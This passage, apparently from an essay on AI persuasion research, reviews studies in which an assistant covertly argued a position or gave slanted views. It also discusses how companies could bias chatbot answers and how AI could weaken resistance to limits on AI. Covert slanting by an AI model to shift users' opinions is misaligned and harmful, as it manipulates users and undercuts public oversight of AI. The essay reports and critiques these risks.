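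Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a ballot proposal, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero. The assistant had few chances to raise the subject. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 per cent still hadn't by the end. Opinion moved very little even among those who had encountered it, and users whose habits gave the assistant more chances moved no further than the rest.

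Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This is a small example of the negative feedback that Jedlička wants these accounts to include.

A smaller test in the same study is less reassuring. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave half of them a slanted, favorable view and the others a balanced one. The slanted view moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A company could similarly protect its business by slanting its chatbot's answers when someone asks whether a bank should need human loan officers, without having to bring up the topic itself. Velez and colleagues point out, though, that outsiders could catch this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

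Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. Neither study tested this. Most participants only had to give an opinion. Some participants whom a chatbot turned against a basic income of $1,500 a month might have gained from it, but they gave up nothing by answering. The donors gave up at most £1, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity anyway. The human persuaders also worked alone rather than in teams. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to see whether AI could get people to hand over their savings, for example, or sign away a right they needed, and they could hardly do that ethically.

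The prediction may therefore be correct, but it offers less protection than it seems to. People can gradually lose influence without anyone acting against their own interests. A voter might stop supporting human review of loans because a chatbot explained that automated loans are cheaper, and that voter may really get a cheaper loan. AI has been better than trained people at changing opinions about policy, and campaigns for or against limits on AI depend on such opinions.

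The effect on resistance depends partly on who can use this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap AI advocates could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. They also warn that even if everyone had equal access, the companies supplying the models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People campaigning for strict limits on AI companies would then need those companies' permission to use the best AI advocate.

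AI might also weaken resistance through emotional attachment rather than argument. Jedlička describes an experiment in which young children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. We can't infer from this how the children will vote as adults, but people who have confided in an AI companion since childhood may see a proposal to restrict it as an attack on a friend.
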